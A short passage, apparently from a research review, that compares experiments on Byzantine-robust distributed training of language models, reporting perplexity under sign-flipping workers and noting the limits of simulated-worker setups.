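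Bolatov and colleagues trained a much smaller language model, with 0.4 million parameters, on Shakespeare. With 3 of 20 workers sending plain sign flips, Byz-NSGDM reached a per-character perplexity of 10.2 to 10.3. Most methods in the comparison finished between 10 and 12.

Both studies simulated their workers. Malinovsky and colleagues ran each trial on a single graphics processor and describe the experiments as checks of a mechanism, not as guarantees of security in a real deployment. Such simulations leave out late messages, machines that drop out and attackers who return under new names.

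The ALBERT-large run by Gorbunov and colleagues came closer to those conditions but did not compare step rules. The SignMuon experiments used much larger language models, but every worker was honest.
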